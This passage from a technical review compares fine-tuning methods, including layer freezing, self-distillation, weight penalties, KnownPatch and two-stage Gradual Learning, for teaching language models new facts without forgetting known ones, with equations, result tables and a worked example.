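It is less clear which layers to freeze in a larger model. In an appendix on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, Kaplan and colleagues claim that training the whole attention block still causes forgetting, and they recommend updating just one of the matrices inside the attention layers. The accuracies they report for separate matrices are for the smaller model, so the two statements may both be true, but developers would have to test their own model.

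### Self-distillation

Self-distillation lets the model learn new facts but penalises it for changing its other predictions. Kaplan and colleagues first train the model for one epoch on known facts, which teaches it the question format. They save a copy, called the teacher, and never update it again. The model then trains on known and unknown facts together with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta;\theta_1).$$

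$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual cross-entropy, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\theta_1$ for the teacher's. The second term measures how far the model's predictions are from the teacher's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{\tau^2}{|M(y)|}\sum_{j\in M(y)}\mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathrm{softmax}(z_{\theta_1,j}/\tau)\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(z_{\theta,j}/\tau)\Big)\right].$$

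Here $z_{\theta,j}$ is the model's vector of raw scores for all possible tokens at position $j$, and $M(y)$ is the set of non-padding positions in the example. A temperature $\tau$ below 1 gives more weight to the most likely tokens. The defaults are $\lambda=1$ and $\tau=0.5$.

A simplified case with $\tau=1$ and one-token answers shows how a model can learn a fact despite the penalty. If the target is $a$ and the teacher gives answer $y$ a probability of $p_y$, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are

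$$q_y=\frac{\mathbb{I}(y=a)+\lambda p_y}{1+\lambda}.$$

Suppose the teacher assigns probability 0.6 to the invented town of Bergadena being in Italy, and 0.2 each to Greece and Spain. The target is Greece. With $\lambda=1$, the loss is lowest when the model assigns 0.6 to Greece, 0.3 to Italy and 0.1 to Spain. The model now answers "Greece", so it has learned the fact, and Italy is still three times as likely as Spain. Ordinary SFT would keep raising the probability of Greece toward 1, and each update would also change the model's answers about similar places.

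Held-out accuracy was lowest when the teacher was a copy of the base model, which makes a poor teacher because it hasn't learned the format. Copies from after the first epoch were also worse, and accuracy fell further with each later copy.

With the default settings, the small Qwen model learned 93.4% of the new facts and ended at 90.8% on held-out known facts, about 2 points below the peak. Ordinary SFT lost about 15 points. The two larger models ended at about 95% on held-out facts, compared with 85–86% after ordinary SFT. The benefit was greater for MaybeKnown facts, on which the small model ended at about 58% instead of 43%, but there was none for WeaklyKnown facts.

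Self-distillation gave the larger models nearly the same held-out accuracy as training on known facts alone. The small model reached 95.8% when it trained only on known facts, 5 points more than with self-distillation, although Kaplan and colleagues describe the two methods' accuracy as matching.

#### Why penalising weight changes does less

It might seem simpler to penalise changes in the parameters themselves. Kaplan and colleagues tried several methods of this kind and report each at its best setting:

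| Method | Held-out known facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay, which shrinks all weights toward zero | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty on distance from an earlier copy's weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

EWC penalises changes more heavily in the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, which it normally identifies using data from those tasks. The pre-training data was unavailable, so the researchers estimated each weight's importance from a sample of known facts, which may have put EWC at a disadvantage. A stronger EWC penalty raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new facts.

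The associative-memory model offers an explanation. The size of the weight change from one training step on new subject $j$ is

$$\|\Delta W\|=\eta\,\|u_a-\bar u\|\,\|k_j\|.$$

This expression doesn't include the key of a known subject such as Milan. In the earlier invented example, Milan's key had an overlap of 0.7 with Bergadena's and 0.1 with a random identifier's. Steps of equal size on Bergadena and on the random identifier would incur the same weight penalty, although the step on Bergadena would change Milan's scores seven times as much. Self-distillation instead penalises the changes in answer scores through which interference causes forgetting.

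This explanation is incomplete because the distillation penalty is also computed only on the training questions, and Milan may not be among them. Kaplan and colleagues argue that the protection extends to other known places because the model represents them similarly. They don't test that step directly, but another experiment shows which part of the penalty reduces forgetting. They taught the model 10,000 facts about city-like names and applied the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position. Forgetting fell from about 10 points to 3, the same reduction as with the full penalty. With 76 random tokens, it stayed at about 10. The protection therefore comes from preserving the relative probabilities of plausible answers, such as Italy and Spain in the example.

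### The test on Alpaca

Kaplan and colleagues also tried freezing and self-distillation on their Alpaca examples. They measured reply quality with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model, here Llama 3.3 70B, compares each reply with a reference answer. The score is the share of replies judged better than the reference, with ties counting as half. The base model scored 38.8% and answered about 82% of the known-fact questions correctly.

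| Training | AlpacaEval, epoch 4 | Known facts, epoch 3 | Known facts, epoch 4 | Known facts, epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 86.9% | 80.3% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 84.7% | 84.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 85.2% | 84.7% | 86.0% |

Both methods kept more known facts than ordinary SFT by the end of training. The sizes of the differences are uncertain because the test sets were small. The final gap of 5.7 points between ordinary SFT and self-distillation comes from 13 of the 229 factual questions. AlpacaEval used 200 instructions, and the same base model scored 37.8%, 38.8% and 39.8% in three evaluations, so self-distillation's lead of 1.8 points could easily be chance. Training only the attention layers seems to have reduced quality somewhat at epoch 4, but that model had scored 50.3% at epoch 2.

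The results also show that early stopping can be hard to time. The researchers compared AlpacaEval scores at epoch 4 because both fully trained models scored highest at that point. With ordinary SFT, accuracy on known facts had peaked one epoch earlier and then dropped by 6.6 points, so a developer who watched only reply quality would have stopped too late. With either of the other methods, accuracy on known facts differed little between epochs 3, 4 and 5.

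The researchers graded facts only to build the test, and all three models trained on the raw Alpaca data. Developers can therefore use self-distillation without first finding the unfamiliar examples, though they have to run a second copy of the model during training. The test didn't measure how many new facts each model learned from Alpaca, so the evidence that self-distillation preserves new learning comes from the short questions.

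### Changing the order of the examples

KnownPatch, a method from Dang and colleagues, puts a small number of known facts at the end of training without changing the loss. They tested it on the fictional biographies in a worst case where all the earlier training examples were unknown. The known examples made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the training data. With 4,000 training questions, the number used in their other experiments, 5% would be 200 questions.

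With a 20% patch, the model nearly matched the accuracy of a model trained entirely on known facts on the biographies, and slightly exceeded it on real questions from EntityQuestions. The second result is modest, because the all-known model answered only about a fifth of those questions correctly. A 5% patch recovered less accuracy but still did much better than training on the same examples in shuffled order.

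Known examples give the model practice in recalling facts from the biographies no matter when the examples appear in training, so practice alone can't explain why putting them last works better. Dang and colleagues attribute the benefit to restored attention to the name in the question, and that attention did rise along with accuracy.

The method requires only enough graded facts to fill the patch. But all the test questions concern known facts, so the results don't show how many new facts the model still remembers after the patch. Training on a final block of known facts might make the model forget some of what it has just learned.

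An older method trains in two stages and grades the facts before each one. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) first trained Qwen2 7B only on MaybeKnown facts, then regraded all of the roughly 169,000 training questions. The second stage used the facts that were now MaybeKnown, including some that had been WeaklyKnown or Unknown. In each epoch they also mixed in a random 20% of the facts that were now HighlyKnown, to protect them from being forgotten.

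Test accuracy rose from 32.98% after the first stage to 33.80% after the second, and from 39.16% to 39.59% for Llama 3 8B. Accuracy on questions that Qwen2 had originally answered well rose from 85.0% to 86.9%. Neither training for more epochs in the first stage nor adding a third stage gave a similar gain.

Li and colleagues suggest that a model can work out new facts from related ones it has just consolidated. After the first stage, 10.7% of the facts that had been WeaklyKnown or Unknown received a higher grade, although the model hadn't trained on any of them. But when the researchers graded the same untrained model twice, about 5% of such facts moved up by chance, so perhaps half of the improvement is noise. The number of WeaklyKnown or Unknown questions also barely fell, from about 97,800 at the start to about 97,200 after both stages. The method mostly helps the model make better use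 of partly known facts, and it offers little to a developer who needs the model to learn the rest.

### What happens to guesses on unknown queries

Kaplan et al. and Dang et al. measure success by accuracy on facts the model knew before. Li et al. also report accuracy on Unknown test questions, which was about 2% after the second stage. They don't report whether the other replies were guesses or refusals. A model could keep all its old facts and still invent an answer to every question beyond its knowledge, as it learned to do from its unfamiliar targets.

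Such guesses may well persist with these methods. A model with frozen feed-forward layers can't memorise most of its unfamiliar examples, and a model stopped early hasn't yet done so. Kang and colleagues derived the blind guess for models in this situation. KnownPatch ends training with more questions that all have specific answers. Self-distillation pulls the model toward a teacher trained only on specific answers, so it probably preserves the teacher's tendency to guess.

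Developers could discourage guessing by keeping the true answers for the facts they want to teach and adding other unfamiliar questions with refusals as targets. But until the model memorises the individual examples, its best blind guess would be a mixture of both kinds of target.

A different teacher might avoid this conflict. Suppose the teacher had already learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions and, for Bergadena, gave "I don't know" a probability of 0.9 and Greece almost none. In the simplified case with $\lambda=1$ and $\tau=1$, the best probabilities for the model would be about 0.5 for Greece and 0.45 for "I don't know". The model would barely learn the new fact, while the penalty kept it close to the teacher's abstentions on other unfamiliar questions. Testing this would require a second held-out set made up of Unknown questions, with refusals and wrong answers counted separately.
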